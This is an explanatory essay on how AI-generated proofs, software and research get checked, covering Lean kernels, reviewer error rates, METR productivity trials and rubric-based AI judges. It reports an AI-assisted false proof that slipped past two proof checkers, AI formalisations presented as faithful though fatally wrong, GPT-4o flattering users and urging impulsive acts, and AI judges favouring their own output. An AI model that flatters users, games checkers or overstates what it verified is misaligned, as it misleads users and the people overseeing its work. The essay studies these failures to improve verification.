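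The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends the tool comparator for any proof that might be malicious, and it counts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. It also warns that Lean can establish that a statement has been proved, but not that it is the intended statement. Even with comparator, a person still has to write or read the short file that states the theorem.

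People also check which axioms the proof uses, because whoever wrote it could have added the desired conclusion as an axiom. Lean can list the axioms, and ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones. After that, confidence in the proof depends on the correctness of the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs.

### A false proof that two checkers accepted

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

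The disproof was wrong. De Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Kiran Gopinathan reduced it three days later to a short proof of `False`, a statement that is false by definition. Anyone who can prove `False` can prove anything, because a contradiction implies every statement. The Lean team produced a fix within an hour of the report.

The kernel had skipped a check. Lean users can define new types of object, and one definition can contain another. To process such a nested definition, the kernel generated an auxiliary type. This type omitted any parameter that the definition never used, so the kernel never checked that parameter's contents. Lean's normal interface would have caught the bad parameter, but a program can bypass it and send a definition straight to the kernel.

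Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another language, Rust. Nanoda did examine the parameter, but the version in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug that made it accept the expression in that parameter. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the public report of nanoda's bug.

Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the rival proof checker Isabelle, took this as evidence against relying on a second checker. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. He compared storing complete proofs for other programs to recheck to towing a spare car everywhere, then finding that it doesn't work either when the first one breaks down. He thought it would be better to keep the kernel very small, with a handful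 of axioms, and to derive features such as recursive definitions from them outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a contradiction.

De Moura's post-mortem, published two days later, reaches the opposite conclusion, that independent checking still works, because the false proof had needed separate bugs in two programs, and the developers of one program had already fixed theirs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had also used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search the Lean kernel for more mistakes, and nanoda caught every one the AI found. This partly answers Paulson, because a false proof that exploited any of these bugs would have failed in nanoda, although the bugs came from a deliberate search and not from false proofs that people had believed.

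A second checker helps more the less its mistakes overlap with the first's. If each of two checkers accepts one false proof in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million. That calculation fails if the second checker copies the first. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had carried over that part of the design. The calculation also fails if an AI searches for a proof that gets past both checkers.

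By October, Lean came with four extra checkers, including nanoda and lean4lean. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the two new ones. Claude wrote the first, con-leche, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. Claude also proved that con-leche is consistent, meaning that its checking method can never accept a proof of `False` if the set theory used in the consistency proof contains no contradiction. The official kernel checked the consistency proof. That proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche, but not in the software that turns its code into a running program. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, which relies on different software, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. The same bug is unlikely to exist in both languages' software.

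De Moura adds that the team is also working on simpler kernels, which is close to what Paulson wanted.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI and written in 17 million lines of Lean. At five seconds a line, one person would need about 12 working years to read it. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof on the grounds that it passed all four of Buzzard's tests.

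The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which takes a complex number *s* and returns another. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it. In words, it reads: for every complex number *s*, if zeta of *s* is 0, *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. The "+ 1" makes the list of exceptions start at −2, since Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

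Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted this statement and the definitions behind it before there was a proof. That answered the first question, so nobody had to assess new definitions while under pressure to confirm a famous result.

Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof, a plain data file that can't run hidden commands. For the third question, the community wrote a file that isolates Mathlib's statement. Two separate programs, comparator and a comparison mode of con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's code proves that statement.

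*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the first day's checks, which Sutherland ran with Claude Code. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. The copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, so nobody had altered its definitions.

| Checker | How it differs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
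| Official kernel | The original, written in C++ | Accepted every module on the first day and the exported proof by the next |
| nanoda | Written independently in Rust | Accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Written in Lean, close to the official design | Accepted every module, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche | Written in Lean and proved consistent | Accepted the exported proof in just over 3 minutes |
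| con-ron | Con-leche's method in Rust | Accepted the exported proof by the next day |

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict at first, because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. A newer version of con-leche supported it. Sutherland correctly recorded the missing verdicts as "not a rejection", but they show that checkers still need maintenance as proofs grow more ambitious.

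After these checks, there is very little reason to doubt that the theorem is true. A false proof would have had to pass several checkers with different designs, two of which have themselves been proved correct. Nobody had to understand why the hypothesis is true. Whether a proof is worth less if nobody has read it is a separate question.

### Statements that few people have checked

Most new theorems don't have a vetted statement in Mathlib. In November 2026, Buzzard pointed to a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The statement alone relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib lacked some of the concepts it needed.

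A company called Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement is in Tau Ceti, a library written by AI, and depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. These include definitions of all the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases that fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully, and he thinks the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

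A valid proof is evidence that the definitions are right, because some mistakes would make the theorem false. If the definitions behind a theorem that every finite simple group is on a certain list left out one of the sporadic groups, no valid proof could exist. But the theorem would stay true, though weaker, if somebody added a group that doesn't belong on the list or defined "simple" too narrowly. A person checking the definitions should therefore look hardest for errors that make the theorem easier to prove.

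A larger AI formalisation project went badly wrong at this stage. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. Hales lists the project among the year's milestones, but Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results and found serious problems. Meta had reported that its system formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that what the system had proved in algebraic geometry appeared to be exactly what Mathlib already contained. Meta had mostly used other AI models to check whether the translations were faithful.

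Sometimes the Lean code that comes with a paper doesn't contain the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. By Buzzard's count, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and for around 38 of those (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is impressive but is not the conjecture.

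OpenAI said only that the Lean code went with the papers, but a reader who sees "comes with Lean code" could easily think Lean has checked the headline result. Buzzard suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formal proofs were complete. For many of the other papers, nobody had yet worked through all four questions, although Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code.

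### When Lean checks a different argument

If the formal statement is right and its proof is valid, the theorem is proved, but the English proof published alongside it may still be wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues show this with the polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The faulty proof rests on two false claims, that *p*(*x*) equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and that neither factor is ever negative. At *x* = 0 this product is −1, while *p*(0) is 1. The model instead used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), in a Lean proof that compiled.

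The usual method of translating proofs into Lean can produce a Lean proof that departs from the English one. The AI has a formal statement and an English proof as a guide, and it revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it. The kernel tests whether the Lean proof establishes the formal statement, but nothing tests whether it follows the English argument. If the English proof is wrong, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

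ChatGPT drafted the original proof for *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, then produced a complete Lean version. The mathematicians noticed only afterwards that a step in ChatGPT's draft was wrong because a map that was supposed to send different inputs to different outputs did not. According to the paper, this was confusing as well as worrying, since Lean had already accepted the proof. When they translated the Lean code back into English, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty map with one that worked, and they put the repair in the published paper.

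Bastounis and colleagues write mainly about a proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026. It establishes that in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, a smooth flow under an external force can break down in finite time. OpenAI published an English paper together with Lean code, and the two differ in places.

One difference is in a lemma about solving an auxiliary equation. The English version controls the first *m* derivatives of the solution by using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, whereas the Lean version needs *m* + 5. The English argument splits the input into waves, each with a frequency *k*:

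- Having *m* + 4 derivatives keeps each wave's size below a constant times (1 + |*k*|)^−(*m* + 4).
- Solving the equation can multiply that size by up to a constant times (1 + |*k*|).
- Taking *m* derivatives multiplies it by roughly |*k*|^*m*.

That leaves at most a constant times (1 + |*k*|)^−3. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near *r* grows in proportion to *r*, so the total behaves like the sum of *r* × 1/*r*³ = 1/*r*², and that sum is finite. The Lean proof uses a cruder estimate that requires one more derivative.

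The arithmetic in the English proof works, so this lemma is probably fine as written, with four derivatives. But Lean did not check that version, and anyone who cites it is relying on the English proof. The extra derivative does no harm to the final theorem, because the functions involved have derivatives of every order.

The other, larger difference is in a step where the paper limits the effect of pressure far from the centre of the flow. The English bound depends only on a measure of how large a velocity is, while the Lean bound also depends on how sharply that velocity changes from place to place, and neither bound can simply replace the other. The English proof cites a general theorem about a family of operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof uses only a special case that is easy to prove from scratch, which is why its bound has the extra term.

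Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they say they are not claiming that OpenAI's English proof is wrong. But they conclude that the English paper needs the same peer review as any other. That review matters to a mathematician who wants to learn the method or reuse a lemma, but not to someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true.

They also argue that no computer program can translate faithfully in every case. Their proof builds on the example of the number *r* that turned out not to exist. For some families of more complicated equations, no program can always decide whether such a number exists. This limit concerns the worst case, and it also applies to a human translator who follows any fixed procedure. We can't use it to estimate how often AI mistranslates ordinary mathematics. The comparison with OpenAI's paper is more useful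 evidence for that.

### Bugs in formally verified software

Developers can also prove that a program meets its specification, the written statement of what it is supposed to do. But even with such a proof, the customer-sorting function could return an incomplete list if the code that loads the customers loses one.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for such failures in three research systems. Each runs on several servers that must keep their data consistent even when machines crash or messages go missing. The researchers read the code, tested it under simulated faults and found 16 bugs:

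| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unverified code that connects the system to the network and disk | 11 | A server deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A fault in the tools could make an incorrect program pass verification |
| Specification | 2 | The specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once |

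The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, and found none. Such protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and the researchers found many recorded protocol bugs in mature systems without proofs. The failures came from a few hundred lines of code and specification surrounding the protocols, where developers had made false assumptions. One server's code, for example, was written as if a single read from the network would always return a complete request, so the server crashed when it received half of one.

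A software specification that omits a requirement is like a theorem that is too easy. The server ignored duplicate requests, as it should, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this feature off, and the altered program still passed verification. If the requests were payments, a customer could pay twice. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this guarantee. They added a comment to the code to say so.

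Three prototypes and 16 bugs are too few to give a general rate, and verification tools have improved since 2017. But the seven-line change is an example of a useful technique that the researchers call negative testing, in which someone breaks the program on purpose and checks whether verification fails. If it still passes, either the broken part didn't matter or the specification is missing something, and a person has to decide which.

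## When does a person's judgement get it wrong?

Researchers test human readers much as Fonseca and colleagues tested a specification. They plant errors in a piece of work, ask people to review it as usual, and count the errors the reviewers report.

### Errors planted in scientific papers

For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, missing about 70%. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper helped little. These results are typical of controlled trials, in which reviewers found between a quarter and a third of planted errors, according to the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

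Reviewers caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, more often than any other error. Reviewers of medical trials know to look for it, but fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejecting a paper had noticed it. Reviewers did particularly badly on errors related to the study's context.

These counts can understate what a reviewer noticed. In a letter to Times Higher Education, an unwitting participant in another *BMJ* test, which had eight planted errors, recalled listing three fatal flaws, calling the paper unpublishable and offering to look further if the editors wanted more. That reviewer would score only three out of eight despite reaching the right verdict. Stopping early in this way doesn't explain the low counts of reviewers in Schroter's study who did not reject the papers. They had no fatal flaw to stop at, and they found fewer errors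 than the reviewers who did reject them.

### Why readers miss errors in AI work

Biro and colleagues ran a similar test on AI output in 2025. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. It was a small simulation, and other errors might be easier or harder to spot. But each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, so a single well-hidden mistake can't explain the result.

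One reason people misjudge AI work is that it is fluently written. People often write vaguely or clumsily about things they don't understand, so readers learn to treat bad prose as a warning. A participant in the interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) could sometimes tell that ChatGPT was wrong from its odd phrasing. But this clue is unreliable, because a language model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent wording and citations can hide factual errors from the people evaluating an answer. Training a model to win people's approval can make the problem worse.

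Human review works much better on some other kinds of machine output. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense, which makes the mistake easy to see. This probably explains part of the contrast with Biro's doctors, though the studies also differ in other ways.

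Time pressure matters because checking a fact takes longer than checking a sentence. A doctor can fix awkward wording from the draft alone, but has to search the patient's record to check that a treatment took place. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, junior doctors edited summaries of hospital stays, some written by physicians and some by AI. They made over 20% fewer edits to the AI summaries, although these were 25% longer. Senior doctors then judged the edited AI summaries more complete, but rated them about one point worse on a ten-point scale for made-up details, most of which were minor. The study presents this as the first evidence that AI drafts may lead doctors short of time to make more errors in their records.

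Readers also tend to check for the kinds of error they are used to finding. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Some of the fakes were obvious to anyone who looked, such as one that named an author "Firstname Lastname". But reviewers concentrate on methods and results and don't routinely look up references, because until recently few authors had a tool that invented them. The study covers only accepted papers, so it can't be used to estimate how often reviewers catch a fake.

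Omissions are hard to notice for a different reason. The reader has to think of something that isn't on the page. AI reviewers have the same difficulty. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were passages Litvak had deleted.

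Finally, the reader may not know enough. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft recorded a splint that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from the draft removed the error, and the least experienced one left it in. This is a single error, but *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem among specialists working slightly outside their subject. Researchers who knew how to train language models by reinforcement learning were slower and less accurate when they checked a report on how such models look up documents. Their attention also faded over long sessions.

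### Labelling claims from scratch and auditing disputes

The main DeepFact experiment removed as many of these handicaps as possible. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students who had published in the field they would be checking. Each student wrote six research questions, AI systems produced reports on them, and the student chose the three reports they felt most confident about verifying. They then judged whether the scientific literature supported particular claims in each report. The researchers already knew the correct answers for 143 of the claims, and students had to do well on these to receive full payment.

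The students judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly, or 60.8%. They would have scored 84% by marking every claim as unsupported, because 120 of the claims were false. But they didn't know the proportion, and most of the ordinary claims in the reports were true, so they had reason to expect a claim to be true. At most 23 of their 56 mistakes can have been rejecting a true claim, so they must have accepted at least 33 false ones, more than a quarter of the planted errors.

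Next, an AI fact-checker went through the same claims. Wherever it disagreed with the current answer, it had to supply a verdict and evidence, and the student decided whose case was stronger. The students did this three times, with a better fact-checker each time, and their accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. (The paper calls this four rounds because it counts the first one, in which the students worked alone.)

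The task had become easier. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an article about the project, explains that an expert who starts from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a judgement, while an auditor has two written cases to compare. The students also knew from the disputes where to look. They had to judge all 621 claims in the test set in the first round, but only 361, 247 and 182 in the three audits. Together, the audits took about a third of the total expert time.

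The results of the first audit show what each side contributed:

| Before the audit | Hidden claims | What the expert did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 64 | Kept the right answer every time |
| Expert wrong, AI right | 40 | Switched to the right answer on 32 |
| Expert right, AI wrong | 23 | Kept the right answer on 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | Corrected none |

The AI alone was right on 104 claims and the experts alone on 87, but after the audit the experts were right on 115. The method's weakness, shown in the last row, is that there is no dispute to audit when the expert and the AI make the same mistake.

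The rise to 90.9% doesn't isolate the effect of auditing, because the later fact-checkers were stronger and found better evidence, and the students were seeing the same claims for the third or fourth time. Huang and colleagues had no comparison group that only rechecked its own answers, so some of the gain may have come from rechecking.

### Feeling faster with AI

People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In Biro's study, 80% of the doctors agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload. But Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, reports that editing such drafts may take longer than writing a reply from scratch.

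Experienced software developers misjudged how AI affected their speed in a randomised trial by METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

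The developers recorded their own working times, so the same people supplied both the measurement and the mistaken impression. They could time each task with a clock, but they did each task only once, so they could not observe how long it would have taken the other way.

With so few developers, the size of the slowdown was uncertain, and the AI tools they used, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are now long out of date. METR (2025) said soon after the trial that the sturdier lesson was that people are bad at estimating their speedup. METR (2026) then reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025:

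| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same developers, later study | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, later study | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the newer figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. Those were probably the tasks where AI would have saved the most time. METR now thinks AI probably speeds developers up, but it can't say by how much.

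People's estimates of their gains from AI have grown. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The developers of 2025 were wrong even about the direction of the effect, and although today's users are probably right about it, their impressions are still poor evidence of its size.

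### Good work that looked wrong

A reader can also reject good work because it is unfamiliar. In 2016, for example, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match of the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone further from the edge of the board than a professional normally would at that stage. Commentators at first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human would play the move was about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won that game and went on to win the match by four games to one.

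The formal criterion here was the result of the game under the rules of Go. Players sometimes win despite a bad move, so the result can't prove that move 37 was good. Professionals came to admire the move after seeing how useful the stone became later in the game, which was a second sense-check with more information than the first.

Physicists have had similar surprises. In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published designs that their AI software had found for detectors of gravitational waves, the tiny distortions of space that colliding black holes produce. One design sent the laser light around an extra ring several kilometres long before measuring it. Adhikari told *Quanta Magazine* that he would have called the idea ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. The criterion was the detector's sensitivity in a physics simulation, and the software's best designs beat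 the best human ones. The researchers took months to work out that the ring used an old theoretical idea for reducing quantum noise. Nobody has built the detector, so it is not known whether engineers could make it work at a reasonable cost.

Another design from Krenn's group has passed a laboratory test. The group's software proposed a way to entangle particles of light, which means linking them so that measurements on them are correlated. The method differed so much from the standard one that the physicists first suspected an error. In 2024, a team at Nanjing University built a version and confirmed the entanglement by measuring the correlations.

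An expert's sense of what looks right comes from designs people have already tried, and in all three cases a program had searched beyond them. Each field also had a criterion that everyone accepted before the strange result appeared. An unusual legal argument or business plan has no such test, so if an expert wrongly rejects it, nobody may ever find out. That makes false rejections hard to count. The famous cases don't show how common they are either, because strange AI designs that fail attract no attention. One small measurement comes from DeepFact's first audit, in which experts rejected eight of the 40 corrections that would have fixed their mistakes.

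### Why competent reviewers disagree

Even reviewers who know the subject often reach different verdicts on the same work. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* cites many studies that found low correlations between reviewers' decisions on grants, conference papers and journal articles. A lecture slide from the National University of Singapore describes a 1982 case in which Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 published psychology articles under different authors' names. Reviewers recommended rejecting eight of the nine they judged on their merits, citing serious flaws in the methods. Either the first or the second reviewers were wrong about most of these articles, but we can't tell which from the verdicts alone. Software maintainers in METR's study also accepted only 68% of human-written fixes that their projects had already merged.

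One way to understand this is to treat a verdict as a noisy measurement. Suppose that a reader's impression of a piece of work equals its true quality plus a random error, and that the reader accepts the work if the impression is above some bar. The error reflects the reader's tastes, their mood and what they happened to notice. Call its typical size (its standard deviation) one unit, and suppose it follows a bell curve. The chance of a wrong rejection then depends on how far above the bar the work really is:

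| True quality | Chance that one reader rejects it | Chance that two readers disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly at the bar | 50% | 50% |
| One unit above | 16% | 27% |
| Two units above | 2% | 4% |

Readers therefore agree about excellent work but disagree about borderline work. An "accept" or "reject" alone also doesn't show how close the decision was.

Some of the error comes from differences between readers. If every *BMJ* reviewer had been equally likely to find each planted error in the first paper, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 1.4 errors by chance alone. *Keep calm and carry on* reports 1.9, so some reviewers were more thorough than others, or listed more of what they saw. The rest arises within a single reader. About a month after the DeepFact audits, the experts rechecked their ordinary claims with all the AI's evidence in view and reversed about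 7% of their own decisions.

Adding readers reduces the noise. Averaging four readers' independent judgements halves the typical error and lowers the chance of rejecting work one unit above the bar from 16% to about 2%. Extra readers also find more mistakes. If each reader has a 30% chance of noticing a mistake, the chance that at least one of three will notice it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

As with proof checkers, extra readers help less when they make the same mistakes. None of the NeurIPS reviewers caught the fake citations, because none was in the habit of checking them. Readers may also copy one another. When Huang and colleagues added a second expert from a slightly different specialty, that person often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the answers more accurate.

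## Can written rubrics or AI judges catch what a person would notice?

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. Its measurements looked good, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, completing the release on Friday 25 April, and began to withdraw it the following Monday because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

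### What OpenAI had measured

OpenAI used four main kinds of check before the release.

| Check | What it measured | Why it did not stop the release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Performance on prepared questions about maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | None specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether a malicious user could get harmful help, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | A model can refuse to help criminals and still flatter everyone else |
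| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of real users | The users liked the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in use, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check" | The testers noticed a change but described it as one of tone and style |

OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec, a written account of how its models should behave, discouraged it. But nobody had turned that principle into a test that a new model had to pass before release.

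The A/B test was misleading because flattery can raise the ratings it measured. People who hear that their plan is brilliant may well click thumbs-up, and any harm comes later, when they act on the plan. OpenAI had also used such ratings to train the update. The company launched the update because users responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision.

Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was people's impressions and the A/B tests looked good. This promise is meant to catch faults that, unlike sycophancy, nobody has identified yet.

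### How much a tester's unease is worth

With hindsight, OpenAI should have listened to its testers, but a company would struggle to operate if it blocked every model that felt odd. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) points out that such models are common and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. For example, many programmers thought Claude 3.7 Sonnet was worse than its predecessor, but its problems were minor. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals before the GPT-4o release, and nearly all of them were good.

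The testers had also called the model "slightly off" without saying that it flattered people, so their comment didn't suggest an experiment. If they had mentioned flattery, a colleague could have given the model twenty bad business plans and counted how many it praised.

Suppose that one update in 20 has a serious fault the measurements miss. Testers feel uneasy about 80% of these faulty updates, but also about 30% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would flag about four of the five faulty ones and 28 or 29 of the 95 sound ones. If the company held back every update they flagged, it would delay about seven sound updates for each faulty one.

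Even so, an alarm raises the chance of a serious fault from 5% to about 12%, which is a good reason to take a few more days to find out what the testers have noticed. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well, so we don't know how often their alarms are correct in practice.

### How a rubric and an AI judge work

Once someone can say what is wrong, they can add it to a rubric, a written list of points for scoring a piece of work. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they are about to leave their job and put their savings into a café, though they have never worked in one. A rubric for the reply might look like this:

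| Point | Marks |
| --- | --- |
| Names a serious risk of the plan | 4 |
| Mentions the user's lack of experience | 3 |
| Gives a reason for any praise | 2 |
| Has a friendly tone | 1 |

A reply that calls the plan inspired and wishes the user luck gets one mark out of ten. The grader still has to use judgement on each point, but each is a much narrower question than whether the reply is good.

How a rubric combines its criteria matters as much as the criteria themselves. If the marks are added up, work with a serious fault can make up for it by doing well on everything else. If the work must meet every criterion, one small slip is enough to fail it. Work that has a 95% chance of meeting each of 40 independent criteria will meet all of them only 13% of the time. FrontierCode's division of items into blocking and non-blocking is a compromise between the two rules.

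A person can score work against a rubric, but companies increasingly use an AI judge, which is a model that scores AI work. The judge is given the work and instructions, with or without a rubric, and returns a verdict, usually with reasons. Because a model generates text partly at random, the same judge can give different verdicts on the same work, so developers often run it several times and take the majority verdict.

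Running an AI judge repeatedly doesn't remove a bias that affects every run. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) lists three documented biases. AI judges can favour an answer because of its place in the order, because it is longer, or because they wrote it. A developer can detect the first by swapping two answers and asking again. The preference for their own writing is harder to deal with, since the judge is often the same model as the one it scores or comes from the same company.

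### Rubrics that scientists wrote in advance

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics on scientific research that nobody had done yet, so there was no answer key. The study recruited ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, who had written papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. The scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-up studies and set out what each would have to achieve. An AI model expanded these conditions into detailed rubrics, which the scientists corrected.

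Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 studies and wrote a paper on every one. They knew the conditions from the start. GPT-6 Astra then judged each of the 135 submissions four times, and a point counted as met only if at least three of the four verdicts agreed.

To find out whether the rubrics matched expert judgement, Lee and colleagues gave the author of each original paper three of the AI-written follow-ups, without saying which agent had written them. The author answered three questions about each one. The researchers split the answers into separate criticisms and looked for each criticism in the rubric and the AI judge's verdicts. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

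| Question to the author | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Covered, and the AI judge agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the paper achieve the goal of the follow-up? | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| What major weaknesses would you point out as a reviewer? | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Is it anywhere near the quality and impact of your own paper? | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The rubric and the AI judge together reproduced every criticism about the goal, 78% of those a reviewer would raise, and 48% of those about quality and impact. (Lee and colleagues also average the results paper by paper. Coverage is then 100%, 97% and 89%, and agreement on the covered criticisms is 100%, 80% and 69%. Coverage of the last question looks better this way because the rubrics missed most on the papers that the experts criticised most.)

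Some of the missing criticisms would be hard to put in any rubric. One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story" and don't lead the reader through the findings. In another case, the rubric covered the problem but the AI judge missed it. The scientist objected that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The judge rated the paper highly on both rubric points that dealt with this because it compared its method with several others, but those comparisons didn't explain why the method took the form it did.

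The perfect score on the first question is limited evidence because no submission met its whole rubric, so the AI judge never accepted a paper that a scientist could then reject. The comparison also checked whether the scientists' criticisms appeared in the rubric, but not whether the scientists would have agreed with the faults that only the AI judge found, so it provides little evidence about false rejections.

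The main result, that none of the 135 submissions was good enough, depends heavily on the rule that a submission must meet every point. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, met 84% of the points about the research and 98% of those about honesty, but none of its papers met them all. Inadequate files or records counted against 128 submissions, while only 83 missed the scientific targets. Lacking a plan written and dated before the experiments was enough for a submission's records to be judged inadequate.

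GPT-6 Astra was also the judge. AI judges are known to favor their own work, so its first place among the agents is less certain than the general finding that all nine fell short.

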